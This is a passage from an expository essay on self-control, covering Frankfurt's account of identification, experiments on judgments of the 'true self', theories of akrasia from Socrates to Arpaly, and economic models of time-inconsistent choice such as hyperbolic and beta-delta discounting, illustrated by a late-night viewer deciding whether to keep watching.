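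Frankfurt does not think the origin matters. In his view, people become responsible for their characters by taking responsibility for them, whether or not they created those characters. The harmonious will that he calls free might come from causes beyond a person's control, or even from chance. In 1971 he considered a willing addict whom someone else had deliberately addicted, and suggested that both people might be fully responsible for the addict's drug-taking. He compared them to two people who turn on the same light by flicking separate switches at the same moment.

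An outside origin cannot disqualify an attitude by itself. Everyone's attitudes come from somewhere, so if it could, nobody would have any of their own. But some origins may be worse than others. A woman who wants to want a career in medicine because her father would otherwise stop speaking to her has a reason to be suspicious of that wish, even if it fits perfectly with everything else about her.

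Watson tries to deal with such cases by separating values from attitudes that come only from upbringing. Someone may feel guilty at the thought of moving away from her family, or feel that divorce is wicked, while seeing no justification for either reaction. Watson denies that these reactions are her values, although they sound like values when she expresses them. This distinction helps when her considered judgment disagrees with her upbringing, but not when her upbringing has also shaped that judgment.

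Stanovich warns more generally against treating the highest-level desire a person forms as her true self, as he says philosophers tend to do. Nothing in Frankfurt's hierarchy keeps harmful *memes* (ideas that spread from one person to another) out of her higher-order judgments, and she may have absorbed them as uncritically as any craving. Stanovich recommends treating no level as privileged, and borrows the philosopher Otto Neurath's image of sailors repairing a boat at sea. They can replace a rotten plank only by standing on other planks, which may also be rotten. Someone who grew up believing that rest is laziness, for example, may wish she didn't want her evenings off, but that wish is at least as likely to need replacing as her desire for rest.

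Rejecting a desire can itself be harmful. Velleman's example, which Peeters reports, is Freud's patient the Rat Man, who loved and hated his father but acknowledged only the love. Velleman argues that trying to disown the hatred made him ill, and that Frankfurt recommends something very similar. Frankfurt replied that repression, unlike identification, pushes a desire out of consciousness. That reply is hard to reconcile with his later lectures, where he says that people keep unacceptable desires out with "barriers of repression and inhibition", sometimes without being aware of it.

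A person's choices may be least consistent when she is trying hardest to bring her first-order and second-order preferences into line. Stanovich argues that this struggle can unsettle first-order preferences and make them more sensitive to context, which is one reason humans violate the axioms of choice more often than bees do.

### What people call the true self

Much of the appeal of the identification argument comes from the example of the unwilling addict. Most people readily agree that his craving is not really him. Experiments by psychologists and philosophers suggest that his second-order volition contributes little to this judgment.

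*What is the "True Self"?* (2011) quotes a newspaper article in which the philosopher Joshua Knobe discussed a man called Pierpont, whose Christian convictions conflicted with his attraction to men. Knobe suspected that people's views about which side was the real Pierpont would depend on whether they thought a gay life was valuable. He and the psychologists George Newman and Paul Bloom tested this by giving liberals and conservatives short descriptions of people who had changed. Each group was more inclined to say that someone's true self had emerged when the change was one their own side favours.

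Newman, De Freitas and Knobe (2014), in *Beliefs About the True Self Explain Asymmetries Based on Moral Judgment*, ran five experiments with scenarios from earlier studies. In those studies, participants' moral opinions had affected their judgments of what a person valued, whether she was happy, whether she had shown weakness of will, and whether she deserved praise or blame. For example, when someone acted on a desire against her own belief about what to do, participants were less inclined to call her weak-willed if they thought the desire was morally good. They also blamed someone less for a bad act if she was overwhelmed by emotion, but did not praise her less for a good act done in the same state. Newman and colleagues found that a belief about the true self helped to explain all four patterns. People tend to assume that, deep down, everyone has a self that urges them to be good, so a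 person who gives in to a kind impulse seems to be acting as herself.

*Second-Order Desires Are Not What Matters* (Knobe, 2024) uses three versions of a character called Sandra to separate whether a desire is good from her attitude to it.

| Sandra's situation | Her immediate desire | What she wants on reflection | What people tend to see as her true self |
|---|---|---|---|
| Addicted to heroin | To take heroin | To stop craving it | The wish to stop |
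| Averse to heroin, with friends who use it | To avoid heroin | To lose the aversion and fit in | The aversion |
| Choosing between two subjects | To study subject A | To stop wanting A and study only B | The desire to study A |

In both heroin cases, people side with whatever keeps Sandra off the drug. If they judged by second-order preferences, they would side with her reflective wish in every row. In the student's case, neither subject of study is better than the other, so that can't sway people's answers, and most favour the desire the student is trying to get rid of. Knobe suggests that philosophers may have been misled because the desires people reject are so often bad ones. His evidence is stronger for the heroin cases, which match the earlier experiments, than for the student's case, where he reports what most people think without giving figures.

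These findings weaken one piece of evidence for the identification argument. If people think the addict's craving is alien because heroin is bad for her, their reaction is not evidence that her rejection of the craving makes it alien. Philosophers who believe her rejection does make it alien need another argument, such as Bratman's claim about policies.

The findings don't show that second-order preferences lack authority. People might be mistaken about the true self, and Sandra's case can be read in more than one way. Watson allows that if something never moved a person to act, this would count against her claim to value it. Sandra stays up at night reading about A, so people may reasonably doubt that she values B and suspect that she only thinks she ought to. If the story said that she had weighed both subjects for a year and wanted to be a doctor, people might answer differently.

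People can also believe that a desire reveals someone's deepest nature without believing that it should decide what happens to her. If Sandra hands in a form that says B, her friends may be right that she is an A person at heart, but the university should still enrol her in B, because what she studies is her decision. The experiments also give a reason to be wary of anyone who would overrule her on behalf of her true self, since people's ideas of someone else's true self depend so much on what they themselves approve of.

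## How can someone knowingly choose what they judge worse?

On some nights the midnight viewer thinks that sleep is better, all things considered, and presses play anyway. Philosophers call this akrasia. To show why it is odd, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares it with choosing a week in Paris while knowing that a week in Peoria would cost less. That choice isn't strange, because cost is only one consideration. But the viewer has already taken every consideration into account, and people normally work out what is best in order to decide what to do. Philosophers have therefore often suspected that she doesn't really think sleep is better, or that she can't help watching.

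### Socrates on mismeasured pleasures

In Plato's *Protagoras* (translated 1924), Socrates attacks the common belief that a person can know what is best and do something else because pleasure, fear or love overcomes him. He complains that people who believe this think of knowledge as a slave that anything stronger can drag around.

Socrates begins by asking them why they call some pleasures bad. They would answer that food, drink and sex are bad only when they lead to disease or poverty, which are painful. They would also say that military service and surgery are good, although they hurt, because they later bring pleasure or relief from pain. Since these people can name nothing else that makes a thing good or bad, Socrates concludes that by "good" they mean pleasant and by "bad" painful.

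If pleasure and the good are the same thing, one word can replace the other. "He does what he knows is bad because pleasure overcomes him" becomes "He does what he knows is bad because the good overcomes him". Socrates imagines a questioner laughing at this. The good can't have been worth the bad that came with it, or the man would have done nothing wrong. Being overcome must therefore mean accepting more bad in exchange for less good, and Socrates thinks nobody who saw the amounts clearly would do that.

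Socrates thinks people choose badly because they misjudge how much pleasure or pain each option will bring. Pleasures seem larger when they are near, just as objects do. An art of measurement would correct for distance, and anyone who chooses badly lacks it. He concludes in Plato's dialogue that "this yielding to oneself is nothing but ignorance", and that nobody who even believes a better course is available will continue with a worse one. On this account, the viewer acts on her judgment at midnight, but that judgment is wrong because she overrates the episode, which is about to start, and underrates a tired morning that is seven hours away.

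The argument works only if there is one kind of value. If the viewer wants the episode for fun and sleep for the sake of her patients, she gives up something different whichever she chooses, and it isn't absurd to say that one good thing drew her away from another. Even if pleasure is all that matters, there is a problem with Socrates' assumption that a near pleasure loses its power over someone who has measured it correctly. The moon looks larger near the horizon even to people who know that it isn't, and an episode might likewise keep attracting someone who knows how little it is worth. Mele, whom the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites, holds that rewards close at hand can motivate people out of proportion to the value they place on them when they reflect.

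### Aristotle on knowing and not knowing

In Book 7 of the *Nicomachean Ethics*, Aristotle objects that Socrates' view plainly conflicts with experience. If people give in to temptation out of ignorance, the ignorance must be of an odd, temporary kind, because they don't think the act is good until they feel the passion. Some philosophers had tried to defend Socrates by saying that such people have only an opinion about what is best, and that passion can overcome an opinion but not knowledge. Aristotle replies that some people are as sure of their opinions as others are of what they know.

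His own answer is that "know" has several senses:

- **Having knowledge without using it.** A person knows many things that are not in her mind at the moment.
- **Knowing a rule but not that it applies.** A man may know that dry food is good for people, and that he is a person, without noticing that the food in front of him is dry.
- **Having knowledge that is out of reach.** Someone who is asleep, mad or drunk still has his knowledge in a way, but he can't make use of it.

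Aristotle compares the akratic person to someone asleep or drunk, because anger and sexual desire alter the body and sometimes cause madness. When such a person says the right things, this is little evidence that they understand or believe them, since a drunk can recite the verses of Empedocles and an actor can speak lines he doesn't believe. The viewer who says "I really should be in bed" as the titles roll may also be saying the words without fully understanding or believing them.

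Aristotle also describes how the wrong action comes about. For him, practical reasoning ends in an action, not in a further thought. Someone who accepts that everything sweet is to be tasted, and sees that this thing is sweet, tastes it at once unless something stops him. The akratic person has a general rule against tasting, but also thinks that sweet things are pleasant and sees that this one is sweet. When appetite is present, it moves him to act on the second line of thought, and the rule has no effect. Aristotle adds that animals can't be akratic, because they have no general judgments to act against.

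On this explanation, Socrates was partly right, because passion never overpowers knowledge in the strict sense. It overpowers only the perception of the particular case, so the person fails to see properly that this is what the rule forbids.

Aristotle distinguishes two kinds of akrasia. A *weak* person deliberates but then, under the influence of passion, does not stand by the decision. An *impetuous* person acts on passion without having deliberated. The viewer is weak, because she had decided at nine to watch a single episode. Someone who lets the next episode run before she has thought about the time is impetuous. Aristotle thinks people can resist a temptation they see coming, much as they can brace themselves for a tickle. He considers weakness worse and harder to cure, because the weak person gives way to a slighter impulse and has had the chance to think.

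Aristotle thinks neither is as bad as the *profligate*, who pursues every pleasure on principle and never regrets it. He compares the akratic person to a city that has good laws but never applies them, and the bad person to a city that applies bad laws.

The comparison with drunkenness fits people who are in a rage or who repeat good intentions by rote. It fits Austin's diner less well, since he takes his second helping of dessert calmly, with no sign that his mind is clouded. If he is fully aware that one helping would be better, Aristotle has not explained why he takes two.

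### Davidson's three principles

The philosopher R. M. Hare defended a modern version of Socrates' denial in 1952. Hare thought that "I ought to go to bed" is meant to guide action, so anyone who sincerely accepts it also gives herself the command "Let me go to bed". In his view, anyone who sincerely accepts a command to herself will obey it if she can. Someone who says she ought to go to bed but stays up must therefore be unable to go, or must mean only that most people would say she ought to. Both things happen, but it is hard to believe that they explain every case in which people stay up later than they think they should.

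The opposite view, that judgments about what is best have no special connection with action, is no more attractive. As Hare pointed out, ignoring such a judgment would then be no odder than thinking one stone the roundest on the beach and picking up another.

In *How Is Weakness of the Will Possible?* (1970), Donald Davidson tried to keep the connection and still make room for akrasia. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out his argument in detail. He thought that all three of these principles were true:

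1. If someone wants to do *a* more than she wants to do *b*, and believes herself free to do either, then she will intentionally do *a* if she intentionally does either of them.
2. If someone judges that it would be better to do *a* than to do *b*, then she wants to do *a* more than she wants to do *b*.
3. People sometimes intentionally do *b* while believing that they could do *a* instead, and while judging that, all things considered, it would be better to do *a*.

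Let *a* be going to bed and *b* be watching the episode. Suppose the viewer judges that going to bed is better. The second principle then implies that she wants to go to bed more than she wants to watch, and the first implies that she will go to bed if she intentionally does either. So it seems she can't intentionally watch. But according to the third principle, people do intentionally act against their better judgment, and Davidson was absolutely certain that they do.

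His solution depends on the words "all things considered", which appear in the third principle but not in the second. While deliberating, the viewer makes judgments relative to particular reasons, such as that bed is better in light of how tired she will be, or that watching is better in light of how the last episode ended. These judgments are consistent with each other, and neither settles what to do. She can then judge that bed is better in light of all her reasons. Davidson argued that even this judgment is relative to her reasons, so it doesn't logically imply the unconditional judgment that bed is better.

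The encyclopedia compares her to the detective Hercule Poirot. Poirot may think that all the evidence he has seen points to Colonel Mustard, and still not conclude that Mustard is the murderer. Drawing that conclusion is a further step, and he may want more evidence before he takes it.

Davidson's second principle covers only unconditional judgments. The akratic viewer judges that going to bed is better in light of all her reasons, but she does not judge unconditionally that it is better. Since she watches intentionally, she judges unconditionally that watching is better. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Weakness of Will* point out that this part of the theory is clearer in an article Davidson published in 1978. Because her judgment in favor of bed is only conditional, all three principles can be true.

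The viewer hasn't contradicted herself, but Davidson still considers her irrational. She has broken what he calls the *principle of continence*, under which people should do what they judge best given all the available relevant reasons. She has a reason to watch, because it would be fun, but no reason to watch *rather than* go to bed, so she cannot make sense of her own action.

Akrasia of this kind need not involve pleasure or vice. The philosopher Julia Haas discusses an example of Davidson's in the Brains Blog's *Empirically-Informed Approaches to Weakness of Will*. Davidson is lying in bed when he realises he has forgotten to brush his teeth. He thinks it would be better on the whole to stay there and get a good night's sleep, but he gets up and brushes them anyway.

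### Acting against an unconditional judgment

Most later philosophers thought Davidson had explained too little. Bratman's example is Sam, who is depressed and well into a bottle of wine, although he has to be up early with a clear head. A friend asks how he can think it best to drink. Sam replies, "I think it would be best to abstain. Still, I'm drinking."

Davidson's principles allow Sam, while drinking, to judge that abstaining is better in light of all his reasons, but not that it is better without qualification. Yet nothing in the story suggests that he has stopped short of a conclusion. Poirot holds back because more evidence might turn up, but Sam isn't waiting for anything. The only reason to say he judges drinking better is that he drinks, and this assumes the theory that his case is meant to test.

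The obvious remedy is to weaken the second principle. Judging something better would then usually make a person want it more, but mood, tiredness and the nearness of a reward could also affect her desire. Haas offers one idea of how this might work, based on research suggesting that people have at least three semi-independent decision-making systems: a hardwired one that approaches or avoids things automatically, a habitual one, and a deliberative one that compares possible outcomes. On her account, the system most likely to be accurate in a given kind of situation controls what the person does, even if another system assigns more value to a different action. Bedtime is very familiar, so the habitual system takes control and Davidson brushes his teeth, even though he correctly concludes through deliberation that he should stay in bed. The proposal depends on equating a person's judgment with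 the output of the deliberative system, which is plausible, but Haas assumes it without showing it.

However, if what people want most can differ from what they judge best, it is harder to say what distinguishes the akratic person from the unwilling addict, who can't resist. Watson argued in 1977 that the akratic person can't resist either. Christine Tappolet reconstructs his reasoning in a survey of the subject. Suppose the viewer could have resisted but didn't. If she chose not to, or thought it wasn't worth the effort, she had changed her mind about what was best. If she underestimated the effort needed, she made a mistake, which is a different failing from akrasia. Watson concludes that she was unable to resist. In his view, she is to blame and the addict is not, because she should have developed the ordinary self-control that would have stopped her.

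This is difficult to answer completely. People sometimes fail at things they are able to do, as when a pianist fluffs a passage she can play well. But unlike the pianist's mistake, the viewer's choice to press play is intentional. Watson may be right that some people who seem akratic couldn't have done otherwise, but it would be surprising if this were true every time someone ate another biscuit against their better judgment.

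### Holton on broken resolutions

In 1999 the philosopher Richard Holton argued that the participants in this debate had misidentified weakness of will. He accepted that people act against their judgment and was content to call that akrasia, but he said that weakness of will is giving up a *resolution* too readily. A resolution is an intention someone forms partly to withstand desires she expects to have later. Suppose that on Monday she resolves to run on Tuesday, because she knows she will feel lazy. She is weak-willed if she then stays at home out of laziness, but not if she stays at home because she has broken her leg.

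Akrasia and weakness of will can occur separately. *What in the world is weakness of will?* (Holton and May, 2010) describes a smoker who sincerely admits that it would be best to quit but has never planned to. She is akratic, but on Holton's original view she isn't weak-willed, because she has no resolution to break. *Strong-willed Akrasia* (Yao, 2017) describes the reverse case, in which a woman decides against a second helping of ice cream but keeps thinking about the freezer. She remembers that she skipped a helping last week, concludes that she deserves one now, and eats it. Because she changed her judgment before eating, she didn't act against it, but most people would still call her weak-willed.

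Her case shows a problem with the traditional view that acting against one's judgment is always irrational: she could escape the charge just by convincing herself that she should eat the ice cream. The philosopher Alison McIntyre argued instead that it is usually better to give in while admitting that one shouldn't than to invent an excuse. She called staying clear-headed in the face of temptation "a modest accomplishment".

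Holton counts a broken resolution as weakness only when giving it up is unreasonable. He imagines someone who resolves, out of mere curiosity, to drink nothing for two days, and after one day is far thirstier than expected. Continuing would be stubborn, not strong. Yao doubts that strength of will has to be reasonable. She thinks it resembles efficiency, which people can put to good or bad use. Someone in a foul mood might work out the worst thing to do and then do it with great determination. He would be acting against his judgment, but he would hardly be weak-willed.

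Tenenbaum's *Akrasia and Irrationality* defends the traditional view. He describes a diner with anorexic tendencies who resolves never to eat dessert, though it would do him no harm. When dessert arrives, the diner reconsiders, decides he should enjoy himself more, and eats it. This is not irrational. Tenenbaum argues that when reconsidering is irrational, the reason is usually that the person knows she thinks badly when tempted, and so judges that she shouldn't trust her thinking then. If she trusts it anyway, she acts against that judgment, which is akrasia.

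This deals with many cases, but temptation can change the second judgment as easily as the first. The woman at the freezer may persuade herself that she is thinking clearly tonight. Her choice then doesn't conflict with any judgment she holds at the time, and only her earlier resolution shows that something has gone wrong. Holton's own account has a similar problem. In his later work, he treats a resolution as a pair of intentions, one to do something and another not to let desire deflect the first. *Reconsidering Resolutions* (2016) objects that temptation can undermine the second intention as well as the first.

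### What people mean by weakness of will

Holton had also claimed that his account captured what ordinary people mean by the term. Mele used surveys to argue that he was wrong, and that people call someone weak-willed if she acts against either her judgment or her plan. Holton and May then ran their own experiments, and they write that Holton "should have known better" when he made his original claim.

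In one of their experiments, participants read about a man who either went through with a skydiving jump or didn't. Depending on the version, this went against his earlier judgment about what was best, his resolution, both or neither. Going against either one made participants more inclined to call him weak-willed, and going against both made them most inclined to. Mele's "or" doesn't fully explain this result, because it implies that one violation should have been enough.

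Holton and May conclude that "weakness of will" has no strict definition in ordinary use. Central cases have several typical features, such as breaking a resolution, acting against one's judgment, and doing something morally bad. People apply the term less readily as these features disappear. Later experiments by other researchers found that people also call an action weak-willed more readily when it turns out badly.

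Because morality and luck influence how people use the term "weakness of will", it is a poor guide to what went on in someone's mind. Two people could abandon the same resolution for the same reason, and the one whose evening ended in disaster would seem weaker-willed. The results also don't settle whether akrasia or abandoning a resolution is the more basic failing. *Akrasia and Ordinary Weakness of Will* (2019) argues from Aristotle that akrasia is, because people make resolutions to deal with it.

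### Can acting against one's judgment be rational?

Aristotle knew of a case that challenges the assumption everyone so far has made, that a person's judgment is the better guide. In a play by Sophocles, Odysseus persuades the young Neoptolemus to deceive a sick man, and Neoptolemus abandons the plan because lying pains him. The sophists went further and argued that a fool who always fails to do what he thinks best will end up doing good. Aristotle answers that akrasia, properly speaking, is abandoning a *right* purpose, so Neoptolemus isn't akratic.

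Modern definitions rule out this answer, because they require only that the person judge some other action to be better, whether or not it is. The usual example is Mark Twain's Huckleberry Finn, who is travelling with Jim, a man escaping slavery. Huck believes that he ought to turn Jim in, because Jim is Miss Watson's property. But he is fond of Jim, and when he has the chance to turn him in, he doesn't. In making his judgment, Huck gives great weight to Miss Watson's supposed rights and none to his friendship with Jim.

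The philosopher Nomy Arpaly (2000) argued that people like Huck can be acting rationally. Her example, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, is Emily, who has always thought that she should get a doctorate in chemistry. She has become restless and sad, her talents lie elsewhere, and she is nothing like the students who are thriving. Whenever she reconsiders, she discounts all this and decides to carry on, but one day she impulsively quits. Quitting goes against her belief that she should get the doctorate, but it fits far better with everything else she believes and wants. Arpaly writes that "an agent's best judgment is just another belief," and she sees no reason to give it special authority.

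Defenders of the traditional view reply that Emily may have done the right thing, but something was still wrong with how she did it. She left even though she thought she had more reason to stay. Even if she actually had more reason to leave, she was incoherent when she acted, and a person who habitually ignored her own conclusions would gain little from thinking about what to do.

Arpaly and her critics seem to be assessing different things: she asks whether Emily's reasons favoured quitting, and they ask whether Emily's thoughts and actions were coherent. Emily can have good reasons to quit and still be incoherent. She could become coherent either by going back to the laboratory or by admitting that chemistry was a mistake, but only the second would be sensible. So when someone acts against her judgment, it doesn't follow that she should change the action rather than the judgment.

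Tenenbaum questions whether Huck Finn acts against his own judgment at all. Huck tells himself that he ought to turn Jim in, but he does the right thing for the right reasons. It isn't obvious why his musings should be better evidence of his real judgment than his behaviour. Twain can't settle this by stipulating what Huck judges if the resulting description doesn't make sense.

### What the choice shows an observer

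Suppose an observer sees the viewer press play and knows nothing else about her. According to Hare, the observer can tell what she thought best, provided she was able to stop. An economist who equates preference with choice would draw a similar conclusion. On the Brains Blog, Nora Heinzelmann imagines a woman who orders dessert while telling her friends that she would really prefer a good night's sleep. If choice, preference and value always coincide, her order and her remark can't both be genuine. The other accounts let the observer infer less from the viewer's choice.

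| Account | What pressing play shows |
|---|---|
| Socrates | She thought the episode the greater pleasure at that moment, perhaps because it was near |
| Aristotle | Appetite may have moved her against a rule she holds, or she may watch on principle |
| Davidson | She judged watching better, but perhaps not in light of all her reasons |
| Bratman and Mele | She wanted to watch, and may have judged without reservation that bed was better |
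| Holton | She chose to watch, but whether she was weak depends on what she had resolved earlier |
| Arpaly | She may have followed her reasons better than her own judgment did |

A sceptic can also ask whether anyone ever has enough evidence of akrasia. Perhaps the viewer changes her mind at midnight and changes it back at one, so she never acts against a judgment she holds at the time. Tenenbaum answers with the case of a divorce lawyer who knows scandalous stories about a famous client. The lawyer understands that gossiping would be unfair to the client and could end his career, and he has resisted the temptation many times. At a party he finally tells one, and immediately thinks he has done something tremendously stupid.

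It is simpler to suppose that the lawyer acted against his own judgment than that he changed his mind for a minute. A change of mind is possible, but he would have had to abandon a stable, well-founded judgment for reasons he could easily see were bad and then return to it at once, both times with no new information. That would be at least as irrational as akrasia, and much more complicated.

This seems convincing, but it relies on what the lawyer thought and did before the party and how he felt afterwards, which an observer could not learn from hearing him tell the story. It also works best for judgments that are firm and well grounded. If someone's opinion about bedtime changes between noon and midnight every day, an observer has much less reason to think that she ever acts against her own judgment.

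## Why do choices change when the moment arrives?

The viewer may change her mind about bedtime between noon and midnight even though she has learned nothing new about the episode or the next morning. Economists usually explain such time inconsistency by how people discount the future, meaning how much less they value a reward because it comes later.

### Why steady discounting never produces a reversal

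The traditional theory is exponential discounting, in which a person multiplies the value of a reward by a discount factor δ, between 0 and 1, once for each day she has to wait. A reward *x* that is *t* days away is worth δᵗ*x* to her now.

Suppose the episode is worth 10 to the viewer at midnight and a good night's sleep is worth 13 to her the next day. These numbers measure how good each will be for her when it comes. If δ is 0.7, sleep is worth 9.1 at midnight, so she watches. She also preferred the episode a week earlier, when it was worth 10 × 0.7⁷, or about 0.82, and sleep was worth 13 × 0.7⁸, or about 0.75.

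The extra week multiplies both values by 0.7⁷, so it makes no difference to which is larger. In general, if a reward *y* comes *k* days after a reward *x*, she compares

δᵗ*x* with δᵗ⁺ᵏ*y*, which amounts to comparing *x* with δᵏ*y*.

For an exponential discounter, only the delay between the two rewards matters, so this viewer plans at noon to do what she does at midnight, even though she is extremely impatient.

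In *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization* (1955), the economist Robert Strotz proved that only a constant discount rate guarantees that people will stick to their plans. In his example, someone decides in 1956 how to divide her spending between 1957 and 1958. She will stick to her plan if the two years have the same relative importance for her in 1957 as they had in 1956. If her discount rate isn't constant, she will generally want to change the plan.

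Strotz distinguished two reasons for giving a date special weight. He might look forward to drinking champagne on 26 September because it is his birthday, a reason that holds equally in March and in August. Or he might care more about 26 September simply because it is getting close. Only the second reason leads people to abandon their earlier plans. Strotz supposed that most people are born overvaluing whatever is near, and that parents and social pressure teach many of them to plan as if they discounted the future at a constant rate.

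### Hyperbolic and beta-delta discounting

The psychiatrist George Ainslie argued that value falls steeply over the first short delay and more gently after that, along a curve called a hyperbola:

V = A / (1 + *k*D)

Here A is the size of the reward, D is the delay and *k* measures impatience. If *k* is 0.5 per day, then at midnight watching is worth 10 to the viewer and sleeping is worth 13/1.5, or about 8.7, so she watches. A week earlier, watching is worth 10/4.5, or about 2.2, and sleeping is worth 13/5, or 2.6, so she plans to sleep. The two curves cross 32 hours before the episode. They can cross because the first day of waiting cuts a reward's value by a third, while the eighth day cuts what remains by only a tenth.

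Ainslie's 1992 review is the authority that Laibson (1996), in *Hyperbolic Discount Functions, Undersaving, and Savings Policy*, gives for the claim that both animals and people discount roughly in this way. Economists nevertheless tend to use a simpler formula, which Edmund Phelps and Robert Pollak introduced in 1968 and which became popular after Laibson, in *Golden Eggs and Hyperbolic Discounting* (1997), applied it to saving:

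U = u₀ + β(δu₁ + δ²u₂ + δ³u₃ + …)

The terms u₀, u₁, u₂ and so on measure how well off the person is each day, starting today. The factor δ applies ordinary steady discounting. The factor β, also between 0 and 1, reduces the weight of everything after today by the same proportion. If β is 1, the formula is the same as exponential discounting. If β is less than 1, the person has a *present bias*, meaning she gives the present more weight than steady discounting alone would give it.

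Suppose β is 0.7 and δ is 1, so the viewer values any delayed reward at 70 percent of its full value, however long the delay. At midnight, the episode is immediate and keeps its full value of 10, while the benefit of sleep comes later and is worth 0.7 × 13, or 9.1, so she watches. A week earlier, both rewards are in the future. She values the episode at 7 and sleep at 9.1, so she plans to sleep. With these rewards, any β below about 0.77 produces the same reversal.

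Present bias also affects chores. In *Doing It Now or Later* (1999), O'Donoghue and Rabin imagine a choice between seven hours of unpleasant work on 1 April and eight hours on 15 April. They say that in February virtually everyone would choose the seven hours, but that on the morning of 1 April most people would put the work off.

The viewer's ranking changes more than a day in advance with the hyperbola, but with β and δ it changes only when the episode counts as "now". That second formula doesn't specify whether "now" lasts a minute or a day. Ainslie (2012), in *Pure Hyperbolic Discount Curves Predict "Eyes Open" Self-Control*, complains that economists settled on the beta-delta version largely because it kept their mathematics manageable. That seems fair, though the simplification probably does little harm when a choice has a definite moment, such as pressing play.

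### Naive and sophisticated people

People with the same present bias can respond differently to a coming reversal, depending on whether they expect it. O'Donoghue and Rabin call a person *naive* if she believes her future preferences will match her present ones, and *sophisticated* if she predicts them correctly.

A week ahead, the naive viewer plans to sleep, takes no precautions, and watches when the night comes. The sophisticated viewer knows that she would watch. At that point, she would give up as much as 2.1, the difference between 9.1 and 7, for an arrangement that guaranteed she would sleep. Strotz called this strategy precommitment. If no such arrangement is available, she can choose the best plan among those she will actually carry out, which he called consistent planning. For example, she might decide not to start the series during the working week.

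Foresight can also make things worse. O'Donoghue and Rabin imagine a cinema that shows a different film on each of four Saturdays. The films are worth 3, 5, 8 and 13, in that order. In one version, a person must write a report on one of the Saturdays and miss that day's film. In the other, she has a coupon for a single film. In both, β is 0.5 and δ is 1.

| Type of person | Film she misses to write the report | Film she sees with the coupon |
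|---|---|---|
| No present bias | The one worth 3 | The one worth 13 |
| Naive | The one worth 13 | The one worth 8 |
| Sophisticated | The one worth 5 | The one worth 3 |

On the first Saturday, the naive person puts off the report because she would rather miss a film worth 5 next week, which she now counts as 2.5, than one worth 3 today. She reasons the same way on the next two Saturdays and ends up missing the best film, worth 13. The sophisticated person also puts the report off once. But she knows that if she hasn't written it by the third Saturday, she will delay again and miss the best film. She writes it on the second Saturday because she would rather miss a film worth 5 that day than one worth 13 later, which she counts as 6.5.

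With the coupon, the naive person wrongly believes she will hold out for the best film, so she waits. On the third Saturday she gives in and uses the coupon, because a film worth 8 now beats half of 13. The sophisticated person knows she would give in on the third Saturday. On the second, waiting would therefore be worth only half of 8, so she would take the film worth 5. This makes waiting on the first Saturday worth only half of 5, so she uses the coupon then, on the worst film of the four.

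O'Donoghue and Rabin think people are partly naive and partly sophisticated. Some pay to restrict their own later choices, which a wholly naive person would never do. But people also keep expecting to have more willpower in the future than they have now.

Choices are harder to interpret when people anticipate their own lapses in self-control. Someone who would prefer to drink in moderation may never drink at all, because she knows she would not stop at one glass. An observer who saw her refuse every drink could easily conclude she doesn't like alcohol.

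### A planner and a doer

In the beta-delta model, a person is a series of selves, one for each day, and each does what it prefers on its day. Shefrin and Thaler (1978), in *An Economic Theory of Self-Control*, thought that Strotz's version of this idea left out self-control. Strotz had modelled a change of preference between noon and midnight, but not a conflict within a person at midnight.

Shefrin and Thaler's alternative divides a person into a planner, who cares about her whole life, and a series of doers. Each doer controls one day's consumption and cares about nothing else. Left alone, the first doer would borrow against all her future income and spend the money at once. The planner can prevent this by imposing rules, such as a ban on borrowing, or by changing what the doer enjoys, for instance by making her feel guilty. Guilt reduces overspending but also makes whatever she does buy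 less enjoyable, so self-control has a drawback even when it works. Shefrin and Thaler compare the planner to a bank owner who has to decide how far to trust an employee with loans. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences (2017) discussed the model in its account of the work for which Thaler won the Nobel prize in economics.

*A Dual Self Model of Impulse Control* (Fudenberg and Levine, 2006) presents a later version, in which a long-run self and a short-run self enjoy the same things and differ only in that the short-run self ignores the future. The long-run self can make the short-run self pass up a pleasure, but the restraint itself also reduces their enjoyment, in the simplest case in proportion to the pleasure given up. Fudenberg and Levine add that the "selves" could equally be two systems in one brain.

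Suppose the effort of resisting a pleasure lowers the value of the viewer's choice by three-sevenths of that pleasure. Refusing the episode then reduces the value of going to bed by about 4.3, from 13 to 8.7, and she watches. If she could decide a week ahead, she would need no effort to resist, because neither option would give her any pleasure on the day she decided and her short-run self would not care which she chose. Her long-run ranking is the same on both occasions, and only the effort of acting on it changes.

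If resisting a pleasure causes a person discomfort equal to a fraction γ of that pleasure, she chooses, in a case like this one, exactly as a person whose β is 1/(1 + γ) would. A γ of three-sevenths corresponds to a β of 0.7. Fudenberg and Levine point out a similar equivalence in their analysis of how people spend unexpected cash. So someone who saw only the viewer's plan and her choice at midnight could not tell whether she discounts the future in a peculiar way or finds resisting hard.

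### The cost of being tempted

*Temptation and Self-Control* (Gul and Pesendorfer, 2001) models temptation without assuming that preferences change or that a person has multiple selves. It looks at how a person ranks menus, the sets of options from which she will choose later. For example, she picks a restaurant in the morning and a dish at lunchtime. If she expects to be tempted, she may prefer a restaurant that serves no hamburgers, even though standard theory holds that extra dishes can never make her worse off, since she can ignore the ones she doesn't want.

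From four axioms about such rankings, Gul and Pesendorfer derive a formula for the value of a menu A:

U(A) = max [u(x) + v(x)] − max v(y)

Both maximums are taken over the dishes on the menu. The function u measures how good a dish is when it is the only option, and v measures how tempting it is. At lunch she chooses the dish with the highest u + v. The second part of the formula subtracts the v of the most tempting dish on the menu.

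Suppose the vegetarian dish has a u of 10 and a v of 0, and the hamburger has a u of 6 and a v of 3. A menu with only the vegetarian dish is worth 10, and a menu with only the hamburger is worth 6 + 3 − 3 = 6. If both are on the menu, she orders the vegetarian dish, because its u + v is 10 and the hamburger's is 9, but the menu is worth only 10 − 3 = 7. She therefore strictly prefers the menu with only the vegetarian dish, even though she would order the same lunch from both menus. If the hamburger's v were 5, she would eat it, and a menu with both dishes would be no better than one with only the hamburger.

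One of the four axioms, Set Betweenness, requires that combining two menus produces one no better than the better menu and no worse than the worse. Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini (2009) argue in *Temptation-Driven Preferences* that this excludes plausible kinds of temptation. Someone trying to eat broccoli may not know whether she will crave something sweet or something salty. She might manage with a menu of broccoli and a sundae, or with one of broccoli and crisps. If all three are on offer, she will be tempted whichever craving comes, so the combined menu may be worse than either of the smaller ones. Gul and Pesendorfer had acknowledged that larger menus might tempt people more in ways like this, but they excluded such cases to keep their theory close to the standard one.

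### Wanting and liking

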